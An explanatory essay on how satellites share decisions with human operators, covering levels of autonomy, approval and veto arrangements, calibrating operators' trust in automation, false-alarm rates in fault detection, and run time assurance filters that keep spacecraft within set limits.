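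### One satellite, several levels

Swift, the gamma-ray telescope that burned up in November 2026, ranked differently on these scales depending on the task. Its automatic response to a burst was level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, with all four functions highly automated. In the European standard, that response was E3 because an event triggered it. Swift's ordinary observations followed a schedule from the ground, which is E2.

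By contrast, the team at Penn State University that turned Swift to reduce drag analysed the orbit and chose the orientation themselves, and only the turn was automatic. That puts the decision somewhere between levels 1 and 4, depending on how much their planning software suggested. When a reaction wheel failed in January 2022, Swift put itself into safe mode and its team returned it to work the next month. This fault response is F1.

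A single level for the whole spacecraft would hide these differences. Averaging Swift's level 7 for bursts and level 1 for drag gives level 4, at which the computer suggests one option and a person does the rest, which describes neither task. An owner who knew only that Swift was at level 4 would not know whether it might turn without a person's approval. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aviation scale from 0 to 5 that avoids this by rating each of the pilot's tasks separately, such as navigating, communicating and managing the aircraft's systems. They also separate levels of autonomy from levels of readiness, which measure how mature a technology is. Software can have wide authority despite little testing, as DART's did.

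### Approval, veto and notice

Three forms of oversight from the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's scale matter most for satellites, and each needs a different amount of contact with the ground. The satellite can wait for a person's approval before acting, announce an action and proceed unless a person vetoes it, or act first and report afterward.

Approval needs a link down for the proposal and a link up for the answer. With one ground station, the longest gap between passes can be twelve hours, so a proposal made just after a pass ends may take that long to reach the ground. If an operator can judge it during that pass, which lasts at most about 8 minutes, the answer goes up immediately. If colleagues have to review it, the answer waits for another pass, which may be an hour and a half or another twelve hours away. Approval therefore suits decisions that can wait a day, or periods when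 the owner has arranged continuous contact. If the link fails, the satellite does nothing, which is safe only when the decision can be safely delayed.

A veto also needs both links, and the satellite has to wait long enough for them to be available. With one station and eight 8-minute passes a day, a half-hour veto period that starts at a random time would overlap a pass only about a fifth of the time. Otherwise nobody could object, and a system designed for level 6 would operate at level 7. Designers can prevent this by having the satellite act only after its announcement has reached the ground and operators have had a chance to reply. A relay link would shorten the wait to minutes.

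Notifying operators after the satellite has acted requires only a downlink, which can come at any later time. This is too late to stop the action, but operators can correct the result and prevent a repetition. ECSS supports both by requiring that the satellite report every on-board action that changes its configuration or needs a response, and that operators be able to switch off each autonomous function individually. The loss of Hitomi showed that such reports are useful only if somebody is responsible for reading them.

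When operators approve an action hours ahead by sending a timed command, conditions can change before it runs. They can reduce this risk by approving a rule along with the action, such as "fire the thruster at 14:00 only if the attitude is correct and the battery is above 60 per cent".

### Five questions for each decision

The time available to act matters most because it limits the other choices. If harm will come before the next contact, a person cannot approve the action, so the only options are to let the software act or accept the harm. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five professionals from five space-robotics companies in November 2023. Several expected software to make the time-critical decisions even in satellite servicing near Earth, where signal delay is short. One explained that with electric thrusters, which push very weakly, software can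 predict the path ahead and make small corrections before an operator has understood what is happening.

When there is time to consult operators, their role should depend on whether the action can be undone. Notifying them is enough if an error would lose only a picture, but if it would lose fuel or a working instrument, it is worth some delay to let them approve or veto the action. The standard is higher still when the action could harm others.

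Testing matters for the particular situation, because two years of holding an orbit shows little about how a program would behave beside a tumbling satellite. Several interviewees planned to start new missions with more human control and increase autonomy once they had data from space. One expected to use that data to build the algorithms. Starting with more human control is sensible as long as that control is real, because people who merely approve whatever the software proposes produce little evidence about whether it was right.

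The last question is whether the person has information the satellite lacks. One interviewee said that a key part of design was finding out when the human has more information and when the system does. Another valued a human check-in because people on the ground could verify the satellite's sensor readings. The satellite usually has better data on its own state in the last second, while people may know about another owner's plans, a sensor's history of errors or a change in the mission's purpose. If people have nothing to add, waiting for their approval delays the decision without improving it.

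A decision may be urgent, which is a reason to leave it to software, but also irreversible and dangerous to others, which are reasons to leave it to a person. People can usually resolve this conflict by deciding earlier. They can set the conditions for acting in advance, or keep the satellite out of the dangerous situation until a ground station has it in view.

| Decision | How long is there? | Can it be undone? | How well tested? | Who else could be harmed? | What do people know that the satellite doesn't? | Arrangement |
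|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery protection | Minutes to hours | Mostly, since equipment can be switched on again | Well, for foreseeable faults | Rarely anyone | Little at that moment | Satellite acts, then gives notice |
| Choosing images | Seconds to hours | Yes, unless it deletes the others | Varies with the subject | People in the pictures, through surveillance | What users need | Satellite chooses within people's requests, then gives notice |
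| Routine orbit-keeping | Usually days | Position yes, fuel no | Well, through repetition | Nearby satellites | Other owners' plans | Satellite acts within limits, with a veto where contact allows |
| Recovery from an unknown fault | Often days, once in safe mode | Sometimes not | Not for this fault | Usually only the owner | Design history, test results, specialists' advice | People approve each main step |
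| Final approach to another satellite | Hours at a distance, seconds at the end | Not after a collision | Little in orbit | The other satellite's owner, and others if debris results | Independent tracking, the target's condition | People approve each stage; satellite flies it and can retreat |
| New flight software | Usually days or weeks | Usually, if the old version remains | On the ground or in shadow mode | Depends on what it controls | Test results and known flaws | People approve; satellite can return to the old version |

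### Applying the questions

Battery protection is the easiest decision to leave to the satellite. A failed unit that drains power can cause the loss of the satellite before the next ground pass, while switching the unit off usually interrupts work for only a few hours. The main danger is a false alarm, so the ECSS standard forbids fault software to react to a single reading. The software may instead use several consecutive readings or compare two sensors. Under the same standard, ordinary commands should not be able to interrupt a satellite that has started to enter safe mode, to keep an operator with outdated information from stopping the process.

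Routine orbit-keeping is slower, so people can be more involved. Poole and colleagues argue that in very large constellations each satellite will have to detect and correct its own drift, because there are too few ground contacts for operators to do it. Limits on the size of each burn and on total fuel use reduce the harm one bad calculation can do. Collision avoidance uses the same thrusters, but it allows less time and involves the other object's owner, and in many fleets it is now a separate automatic function.

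The most recent change is in how images are chosen. On 16 April 2026 NAVI-Orbital, a program from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the company Loft Orbital, analysed pictures aboard the satellite YAM-9. It uses Google's Gemma 3, a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and produces text. The program classifies each scene, writes a description and answers an operator's follow-up questions, as Juan Delfa Victoria and colleagues describe in *NAVI-Orbital* (2026). People redirect it with requests in plain English. The team explains in ScienceAlert's report that teaching a satellite to recognise something new has until now meant writing command sequences, rechecking the on-board software and sending up new program files.

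In ground tests, NAVI-Orbital put 88.2 per cent of 7,960 images into the right category, such as beach or residential area, and misplaced about 940. ScienceAlert counted only two live captures in orbit, too few to measure an error rate there. The team did not test adversarial prompts, which are requests written to make a model misbehave, and described its work as a test of feasibility, not robustness.

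Of the four functions, NAVI-Orbital automates analysis, while people still choose what to look for. Loft Orbital wants satellites to watch a coastline for oil spills and report only what meets the request. This would also automate the decision about which pictures reach the ground, and a missed spill would be hard to notice because nobody would see the picture. An owner could guard against this by storing the rejected pictures for a while and sending down a random sample. The satellite could also send difficult cases to a larger model on the ground. *Enabling Near-realtime Remote Sensing via Satellite-Ground Collaboration of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that a small model that fitted on a satellite-class computer answered 55.9 per cent of questions about satellite images correctly, while a larger one for use on the ground answered 68.0 per cent correctly. Both kinds of model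 are improving, but computers on the ground can always run the larger one.

Plain-language requests also let people without training in satellite commands direct a satellite, without the rechecking that a software change used to require. That is acceptable for sorting pictures because of where the model runs. On a typical satellite, according to *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026), the computer for such models is part of the payload and is monitored and controlled by the spacecraft bus, which supplies power and basic control. A model that misreads a request on the payload computer wastes time and storage. If it could also command the thrusters, each new request would need the same scrutiny as new flight software.

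People should handle unknown faults because nobody has tested a response to them. Safe mode gives them time to do so. ECSS requires that the satellite be able to survive in safe mode without contact for a period set for each mission, which must be much longer than the ground needs to react. Software can still help with the diagnosis. Google DeepMind's *How Satlyt is building local AI for space with Gemma* describes a company that uses small models on board to read telemetry and diagnose faults, so that the satellite doesn't have to send all its logs to the ground. An operator could start from that diagnosis and check it against the raw readings. Letting the same model carry out the repair would be much riskier, since a repair based on a wrong diagnosis could damage equipment that still works.

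The final approach to another satellite is the hardest stage to assign, because the arguments for human control get stronger as people have less time to act. The satellite usually stops at agreed distances, called hold points, where people compare its navigation with other measurements and approve the next stage. Between hold points it flies by itself and retreats if its readings go outside set limits. A person's power to abort needs limits too. One company in the study by Smith and colleagues let people abort its robot's operations so that they would trust it more, although its representative said that an abort at the wrong moment could increase the danger. For example, backing away after a robotic arm has partly closed on its target could set both spacecraft spinning.

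People should approve new flight software, since there is usually plenty of time to do so. They should also approve changed settings, because the thruster settings that led to Hitomi's loss were only a few numbers. The satellite should keep the old version and return to it automatically if the new one prevents contact with the ground. *Flight Demonstration of On Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite* (Joukhadar, 2026) describes a more flexible arrangement for a low-risk program. SpIRIT replaced its cloud-detection model in orbit with a version adapted using only evidence from the flight. The mission set bounds on the updates, people reviewed small versions of the ambiguous images, and the team compared the old and new models on the same pictures. Wide freedom to update a cloud detector is reasonable because a bad one loses pictures, but the same freedom for attitude control would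 put the whole satellite at risk.

### Levels and teamwork

Some researchers object to using levels of autonomy. In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using them, partly because they focus attention on the computer rather than on its cooperation with the person. On such a scale, more authority for the software means less for the operator. In a final approach, however, the satellite's estimate of distance is more useful when people compare it with their own tracking, and the operator can make a better-informed decision about approval when the satellite reports how uncertain its estimate is. Two systems at level 5 can differ greatly in how well they support this exchange of information.

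The objection holds for design, because a team that has chosen level 5 still has to work out what the operator will see, how long they may take to answer and what the satellite will do if no answer comes. But the levels remain useful for recording who may act, which the staff on a shift need to know without debate. Rating each decision separately and asking what the operator and the satellite each know solves part of the problem. The remaining problem is that a fixed level cannot describe how authority passes between them.

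Smith and colleagues describe three ways of changing who makes which decisions during a task. In adaptable autonomy, a person assigns the level. In adaptive autonomy, the system changes its own level, typically taking on more when the person is overloaded. In performance of autonomy, the system does less by itself than it could, because the person has lost track of the situation. Satellites near Earth mostly use adaptable autonomy for planned changes, and a few automatic changes that designers fixed before launch, such as safe mode. A satellite out of contact cannot detect how busy its operators are, and if it took on more when they were overloaded, it would gain authority just when they were least able to supervise it.

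The ECSS standard shows how these changes work over a mission. From launch until it separates from the rocket, the satellite must not need commands from the ground. It then puts itself into a state in which it can survive for a set period, until the ground takes control. In the first weeks, operators check its equipment. They can enable each autonomous function individually, so they can hand over tasks one at a time, once each function has been shown to work. If they switch a function off during normal operations, it stays off until they switch it on again.

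During a fault, the satellite's automatic protections can conflict with the operators' schedule. For example, the morning's command file may schedule the camera to switch on at 14:00, but at 13:50 the battery protection switches off all nonessential equipment. The standard requires a way to manage such conflicts, which can mean suspending the schedule. If operators later turn the schedule back on, commands whose time has passed must not run. The satellite enters safe mode by itself, but only the ground can start its return to normal work. Operators first isolate the suspect equipment and then give the order, and the satellite completes the change on its own. Operators can also disable entry into safe mode, but the standard calls this a last resort and requires protection against doing it by accident, for example by requiring two separate commands.

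Returning control to people also has risks. Some of the professionals Smith and colleagues interviewed trusted operators less than software, especially under pressure. One feared that an operator would take over and burn all the propellant, and another did not trust operators' decisions until they had developed a feel for how objects move in orbit. A handover is therefore safest when the satellite is stable, as in safe mode or at a hold point, and has already sent down an account of what it did and why.

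Until the end of the mission, operators also keep the power to force mode changes that the satellite was not built for. On-board software has to block these changes, but ECSS requires that operators be able to override the block in exceptional circumstances. Its example is passivation, in which an owner makes a retired satellite harmless by measures such as emptying its fuel tanks and disconnecting its batteries. Once operators force such a change, the standard's guarantees for the equipment's safety no longer apply, so the decision stays with people.

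## What it means to trust a satellite the right amount

Operators who give a satellite authority over a decision still choose how much to rely on it. They can check its work closely or hardly at all, override it, or switch the function off, and these choices depend largely on trust. Too little trust wastes good software and the operators' time, while too much leaves the software's mistakes uncorrected. The right amount depends on the task, the conditions and how well the operators could do the job themselves.

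### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator who could watch every step as it happened, or who had nothing to lose, would have little need for trust. Operators of a satellite that spends most of the day out of contact face both uncertainty and vulnerability.

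Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Hobbs and colleagues define it as the system's real competence at its functions, given its authority and the possible consequences of its actions. By this definition, the same program can be trustworthy for sorting pictures but not for firing thrusters. Reliance is what the operator does, such as letting a planned burn go ahead without checking it.

In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and circumstances affect whether the person acts on that intention. So people can rely on a system more or less than they trust it. Hobbs and colleagues note that people with a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated aid even if they don't trust it. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse in test flights of a small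 aircraft that could fly with or without a pilot. A test pilot sometimes steered along the taxiway by hand because the software drove too gently, although the crew thought the risk of letting it drive was low. An operator who never overrides a satellite's software may trust it completely or may have no time to check it.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See group the reasons for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its past record. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether operators are using it for that.

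Two years of faultless orbit-keeping are little reason to trust a program to approach another satellite. An operator who understands the program's process may know that it relies on a GPS receiver with errors of a few metres, which hardly matter in an empty orbit but matter a great deal 20 metres from another satellite. The program's purpose is another reason for caution, because its designers built it for orbit-keeping. An operator who knew only the program's record would probably trust it too much.

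Trust that rests on one reason can also be fragile. If an operator trusts a star tracker only because it has never failed, its first failure removes that reason. An operator who knows that the tracker fails when it points near the Sun can keep trusting it everywhere else. Hitomi's designers trusted its gyroscope error estimate largely because of its performance. With a better understanding of the process, they would have known what happens if the star tracker drops out while the estimate is high. Operators have the same difficulty with a neural network. They can learn little from its inner workings, so they have to rely on its record and ask how varied that record is.

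### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See distinguish this from resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose a program identifies ships correctly 99 per cent of the time in clear weather and 60 per cent of the time through thin cloud. An operator who expects 90 per cent in clear weather and 85 per cent through cloud has poor resolution, because a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.

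Specificity is how closely trust is matched to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. An operator whose trust is functionally specific may rely on a satellite's battery protection while doubting its image classifier. Temporally specific trust changes as the system's capability changes. This is hard to achieve for a satellite in low orbit because conditions can change several times between ground passes. Operators can adjust their trust only if the telemetry records the conditions in which the software made each decision, such as whether the star tracker was working.

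### Misuse, disuse and the first error

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) use "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

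People can rely too much or too little on the same kind of aid. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one experiment, a computer aid gave its answer first. The students were wrong 27 per cent of the time when the aid was wrong, but 13 per cent of the time when it was right, which the researchers interpreted as misuse. In other experiments, students answered before seeing the aid's answer, then chose whether to earn coupons from their own answers or the aid's on ten random photographs. Even among students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81 per cent chose their own answers.

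The comparison is indirect because one experiment measured single judgements and the others measured a choice made at the end. Even someone who sensibly follows a good aid will make most of their errors when the aid is wrong, so not all of the 27 per cent is misuse. The 81 per cent is clearer evidence of disuse, since those students gave up likely winnings. A satellite operator who sees the software's recommendation before forming an opinion may also be inclined to follow it, although these students were not trained operators.

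Trust often starts high and falls quickly. According to *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (2024), people who have not yet seen a machine work commonly assume that it is perfect, a belief researchers call the perfect automation schema. A single error contradicts this belief, and *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (2023) reports that when expectations are high, trust falls more steeply after a machine's mistake than after a person's. Hobbs and colleagues suggest this is because people see machines as less variable than people. A program's mistake therefore looks like a permanent flaw, while a colleague's may look like the result of a bad day.

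It makes some sense for operators to trust a program less after an error. A program that fails in certain conditions will probably fail in them again, and so will the same version on other satellites. But one error is weak evidence of how often those conditions occur. Software that succeeds 98 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of making at least one error in its first 50 decisions (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). An operator who expects perfection will therefore probably be disappointed within 50 decisions, even if the software is working as well as its tests predicted. Telling operators the expected error rate beforehand gives them a better standard for judging the first failure.

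People do not always rely on a system less when they trust it less. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray in which participants ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days and could operate each of its three subsystems by hand or automatically. One subsystem failed periodically, yet participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control. Habit can keep people relying on a faulty system, or keep them from returning to one that has been repaired.

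Operators who trust a satellite too much or too little find it hard to correct this without new evidence. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, note that people revise their trust when they see something new, but may see nothing new until they change their behaviour. An operator who has switched off a collision-avoidance function gets no evidence that it has improved. Running it in shadow mode can provide that evidence.

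Hiring sceptical operators may not prevent misuse. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for those who scored low. This is a single, unexpected result, but it agrees with research on trust between people, which has found that trusting people are no more gullible than others and often judge trustworthiness better.

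### A rule for overtrust and undertrust

Whether an operator should rely on software depends on how well the operator would do without it. Okamura and Yamada define overtrust and undertrust by comparing three probabilities: the software's chance of success at a task (A), the operator's chance of success by hand (M), and the operator's estimate of A (T). Overtrust occurs when T is above M but A is below M, so the operator relies on software that would do worse than they would. Undertrust occurs when T is below M but A is above M, so the operator rejects software that would do better.

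Suppose an operator classifies faults correctly 95 per cent of the time (M = 0.95) and believes the software does so 97 per cent of the time (T = 0.97). In familiar conditions, the software's true rate is 98 per cent (A = 0.98). The operator rightly relies on it, because it makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions while the operator would make 50. In unfamiliar conditions, such as after a new kind of sensor failure, A falls to 0.80. If T stays at 0.97, the operator still relies on the software, which now makes 200 errors in 1,000 decisions. This is overtrust, although the operator's belief and behaviour have not changed.

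The operator's estimate could even be exactly right on average. If one decision in 18 comes from unfamiliar conditions, the software's overall success rate is 97 per cent, which equals T. Knowing the average does not help the operator to recognise the one decision in 18 that needs a person. The benefit of recognising such decisions depends on how often unfamiliar conditions occur. If they account for one decision in ten, the software makes 38 errors in 1,000 decisions when it handles them all, and a person makes 50. A team that uses the software in familiar conditions and the person in unfamiliar ones makes 23.

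Under this rule, a wrong estimate matters only if it leads to the wrong choice. In the familiar case, the operator slightly underestimates the software but still chooses correctly. Under Lee and See's definition, this trust is miscalibrated because it falls short of the software's capability. The rule also shows why a fixed pass mark for software is inadequate. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), aids that are less than about 70 to 75 per cent reliable may be worse than none. The software in this example exceeds that mark even in unfamiliar conditions, but it is still a poor substitute for an operator who is right 95 per cent of the time.

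People do not know M exactly either. In their full version, Okamura and Yamada compare T with the person's own estimate of M, or self-confidence. If the operator in the example believed they were right 99 per cent of the time, they would reject the software in familiar conditions because they overestimated their own ability, even though they judged the software's ability quite accurately.

Okamura and Yamada's experiment shows how easily people miss a drop in an automated system's reliability. Participants in an online simulation flew a drone along a road and decided at each checkpoint whether to look for potholes themselves or let the drone do it. The drone was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather and 50 per cent in a storm, when people who inspected by hand were right about 86 per cent of the time. The screen darkened, thunder sounded and an indicator showed the drop in reliability.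 Yet participants who received no other prompt inspected by hand only 22 per cent of the time in the storm, compared with 15 per cent before it, a difference that could be due to chance. In another group, a written warning after a doubtful choice raised the share to 63 per cent.

Time pressure may explain some of this reliance. Participants had eight and a half minutes, and the researchers expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds and a manual one 15 seconds. Of the 194 people who started, the results cover only the 116 who inspected enough checkpoints. Even so, the experiment is fair evidence that showing people a reliability figure does not ensure that they act on it.

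### When errors and time have different costs

So far the rule has counted every error equally and ignored the operator's time. Suppose an error causes a loss of C, whoever makes it, and doing the task by hand takes operator time worth W. The expected loss is then (1 − A) × C when relying on the software and (1 − M) × C + W when doing the task by hand. Relying on the software has the lower expected loss when A is greater than M − W/C.

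Take the unfamiliar conditions above, where A is 0.80 and M is 0.95, and add some invented prices. If a wrongly sorted picture costs $20 and checking one takes $5 of an operator's time, the average cost per picture, including errors, is $4 for the software and $6 for the operator. The owner should let the software sort the pictures even though it makes four times as many errors. If the decision is a manoeuvre, where a mistake costs $100,000 and a review takes $100 of staff time, the average cost per decision is $20,000 for the software and $5,100 for the operator. The same level of trust in the software therefore justifies leaving it alone to sort pictures but not to decide manoeuvres.

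The software's errors may also cost more than a person's. For instance, an operator who is unsure about a burn may postpone it, while the software may carry out a wrong one. Suppose that in familiar conditions each of the operator's 50 errors in 1,000 decisions costs $1,000, and each of the software's 20 errors costs $3,000. The operator's errors then cost $50,000 and the software's $60,000, so the operator is the better choice despite being less accurate. But if the operator's time costs more than $10 per decision, the software is cheaper overall.

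Okamura and Yamada suggest accounting for such considerations by multiplying M by a coefficient, which is below 1 when a person has reasons to avoid manual work. The coefficient would be about 0.74 for the pictures above but would have to be close to 1 for the manoeuvre, so an owner would need a different value for each kind of decision. The value would also change during a shift, because an operator's time is worth more when several satellites need attention at once.

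The trust people require before they proceed also depends on the stakes. In the aircraft tests, Wang and colleagues found that required trust was lowest during taxiing, higher during take-off and highest during landing. During take-off and landing, the test pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the software. Five crew members reconstructed these trust levels afterwards from videos and flight data, so they are recollections rather than measurements. Still, the pattern makes sense for one satellite approaching another, because the same navigation error matters more as the distance shrinks.

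### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

Accurate fault-detection software can easily lose its operators' trust. Suppose one satellite in 1,000 develops a fault each day, and a detector catches 99 per cent of these faults but wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy satellites. In a fleet of 5,000, about 5 satellites develop a fault each day, and the detector catches nearly all of them. It also wrongly flags about 50 of the 4,995 healthy ones. Operators therefore receive about 55 alarms a day, of which about 5 are real.

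By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is s × p ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p)), where p is the proportion of satellites with a fault, s is the share of faults the detector catches and f is the share of healthy satellites it flags. Here that is 9 per cent, or one alarm in eleven. Most alarms are false because healthy satellites are 999 times as common as faulty ones, so even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the faults do. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same argument about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly give false warnings.

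Undertrust grows from operators' daily experience with false alarms. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the team spends more than nine hours a day checking alarms, and only about 50 minutes of that goes to real faults. After a few weeks, operators may start to check alarms late or skip those that look like earlier false ones. Dzindolet and colleagues call this the "cry wolf" effect, and Hobbs and colleagues cite research in which frequent false alarms led pilots to switch off critical warning systems. Parasuraman and Riley describe false alarms as a common cause of disuse, which they trace to designers who balance false alarms against missed faults without considering how rare the faults are.

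An operator is right to think that a particular alarm is probably false. Ignoring it would usually still be a mistake, because the alarm has raised the chance of a fault from 0.1 per cent to 9 per cent. If a neglected fault costs $500,000, ignoring an alarm costs $45,000 on average, far more than ten minutes of an operator's time. Calibrated trust also means relying on the detector more when it raises no alarm. Only about one unflagged satellite in 100,000 has a fault, so operators can safely leave those satellites alone.

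Owners can reduce false alarms in several ways, each with a drawback. One is to make the detector less sensitive. If it flagged only 0.1 per cent of healthy satellites but caught 90 per cent of faults, it would raise between nine and ten alarms a day, nearly half of them real. It would also miss a fault every two days, where the original missed one every 20 days. Whether that is acceptable may depend on whether safe mode deals with the missed faults.

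Alternatively, a second detector of the same quality could check each alarm. If the two made errors independently, this would cut the 50 daily false alarms to about one every two days while keeping 4.9 of the 4.95 real ones. Real detectors seldom fail independently, especially if they share a sensor or, like Hitomi's Sun-angle check, rely on the same estimate. Owners can also tell operators how reliable the alarms are, which reduced the cry-wolf effect in an experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues cite.

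### Measuring trust

An owner who wants to find overtrust before it causes an accident has to measure trust. Researchers mostly use questionnaires. A common one, published by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues in 2000, has 12 items about trust in an automated system. Questionnaires address the attitude directly, but they give one value for a whole period and interrupt work. An operator handling a fault during an eight-minute pass cannot stop to fill one in.

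Control-room software can observe how operators rely on an autonomous system without interrupting them. It can record how often they accept a recommendation, how long they take and whether they open the data behind it. But workload, fatigue and habit also affect these actions. Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*. Fifteen people each did 12 runs of a simulated docking, in which they kept a space station centred on a screen and then chose one of two voltage settings with advice from an autonomous system. The researchers used the time people took to confirm the setting as a sign of trust. Such behavioural measures could not accurately estimate the questionnaire answers by themselves, but they could when combined with information about the task or the person's background.

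Physiological signals, such as heart rate, sweating and brain activity, can track a person continuously without asking them anything, but effort or excitement can change these signals as well as trust. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) used them to study twelve participants supervising a simulated system that reported whether satellite data showed troop movements. Participants could accept the system's classifications or open the data and disagree, while also choosing places for the satellites to photograph. The system was right 67 per cent of the time in some sessions and 84 per cent in others, and its explanations were in either terse or natural language.

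Each participant completed four test sessions on different days, with six runs of six minutes in each. Every 45 seconds the task paused and participants rated their trust in the system with a slider, which gave 2,304 ratings in all. Sensors recorded their heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, and the brain's electrical activity and blood oxygen. The researchers also logged button clicks and surveyed participants about their personality and background. From these data they calculated hundreds of possible predictors, selected about 320 on average, and fitted a linear model to the trust ratings.

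They fitted the model to five of the six runs in each session and tested it on the sixth, repeating this with ten random choices of test run. The average predictive Q-squared, which measures how much of the variation in new data a model predicts, was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The typical error was about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The equivalent of Q-squared for the runs used for fitting was 0.83, so some of the fit did not carry over to new runs.

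This is a good result for people whose data the model was trained on. The test runs came from the same twelve people and sessions as the training runs, and predictions got worse when the researchers left a person out of training. With so few people, background scores may partly serve to identify individuals. The model was also weaker for participants whose trust swung sharply, which are the cases an owner would most want to catch. The typical error for individuals ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. Many of the predictors overlap, so the weight on any one of them is poor evidence of what causes trust. One candidate predictor was participants' own answer to a question about how much they had relied on the system. The researchers calculated everything after the sessions rather than live, and they acknowledge that operators are unlikely to wear all six kinds of sensor at work.

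Even a perfect version would estimate only T, so a reading of 0.9 might be overtrust or good judgement, depending on A and M. Glenn Taylor of the company SoarTech works on displays for pilots supervising software in simulated dogfights. In *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (2022), he writes that calibration requires measuring the software's trustworthiness as well as the person's trust, and that it sometimes means telling the person to trust the software less. His team found it hard to compute a reliable estimate of the software's chance of winning.

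Satellite owners can get much of what they need from their own records. They can log each recommendation, the operator's response and the conditions at the time, and add the correct answer once they know it. They can then count how often operators accepted wrong recommendations and rejected right ones in each set of conditions. The log measures operators' reliance on the program rather than their attitude towards it, but misplaced reliance is what causes harm, and no operator has to wear a sensor. The log provides the least evidence about unfamiliar conditions, where evidence matters most, because those conditions are rare. A program that is right only 80 per cent of the time in them has an 11 per cent chance of getting its first ten such cases right.

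## How software keeps a satellite within limits that people set

Run time assurance is a software filter between a satellite's controller and its thrusters. It checks each command during flight and changes or replaces those that are unsafe, enforcing limits that people set. It is meant to keep the satellite safe even in rare conditions, where operators have little evidence about how well the controller works. The controller can be one that engineers cannot fully verify, such as a neural network, as long as they can verify the filter.

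### From a proposed command to an executed one

On-board software estimates the satellite's state, which includes its position, speed, attitude and battery charge. The controller uses this estimate to propose a command, such as a thruster burn. The filter uses the same estimate and a model of the satellite's motion to predict the command's result, then compares that result with the limits. If the command is safe, it goes to the thrusters unchanged. If not, the filter alters or replaces it. The sensors then measure what happened, and the cycle repeats, often several times a second.

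Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the filter works the same way whether a person, a script or a neural network proposes the commands. Engineers therefore do not have to verify the filter again when they update the controller, and a more complex controller does not make the filter harder to verify.

The best-known example of software that keeps a craft within set limits is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighter jets. It predicts when a jet is about to hit the ground, then rolls its wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

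Satellites already have a rudimentary version of software that keeps them within set limits, called safe mode, according to Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*. Safe mode protects a satellite by stopping its mission. Their programme, STARS, a three-year project of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, developed filters that make smaller corrections so that the mission can continue.

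A filter has to account for where the satellite is heading, as well as whether it is within its limits now. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time. Engineers therefore define a safe set, which contains only the states from which the satellite can stay within its limits from then on, using the thrusters it has. The filter must keep the satellite inside that set.

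### Ways to watch and ways to intervene

A switching filter passes the controller's commands until the next one would take the satellite out of the safe set. It then hands control to a backup controller, which might fly a programmed retreat. This design is simple to verify, but the switch is abrupt, and near a limit the filter can switch back and forth between controllers and wear out the equipment. Designers can prevent this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as an operator's approval.

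An optimising filter, often called a filtering design, replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. It intervenes more gently and can handle many limits at once, but it must solve a small optimisation problem every cycle. Satellite computers appear to be fast enough for this. In the STARS tests, most filter configurations took well under 2 milliseconds on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, while a controller running ten times a second has 100 milliseconds per cycle.

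Backup controllers also differ in purpose. A recovery controller only gets the satellite out of a particular danger, such as a predicted collision, and then returns control. A reversionary controller takes over the task. If a neural network flies badly while approaching another satellite, a recovery controller would back away and let the network try again, whereas a reversionary controller would finish the approach with an older, scripted method. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, suggest switching to an alternative controller when monitoring software, called a watchdog, reports low confidence that the current controller is still performing as tested.

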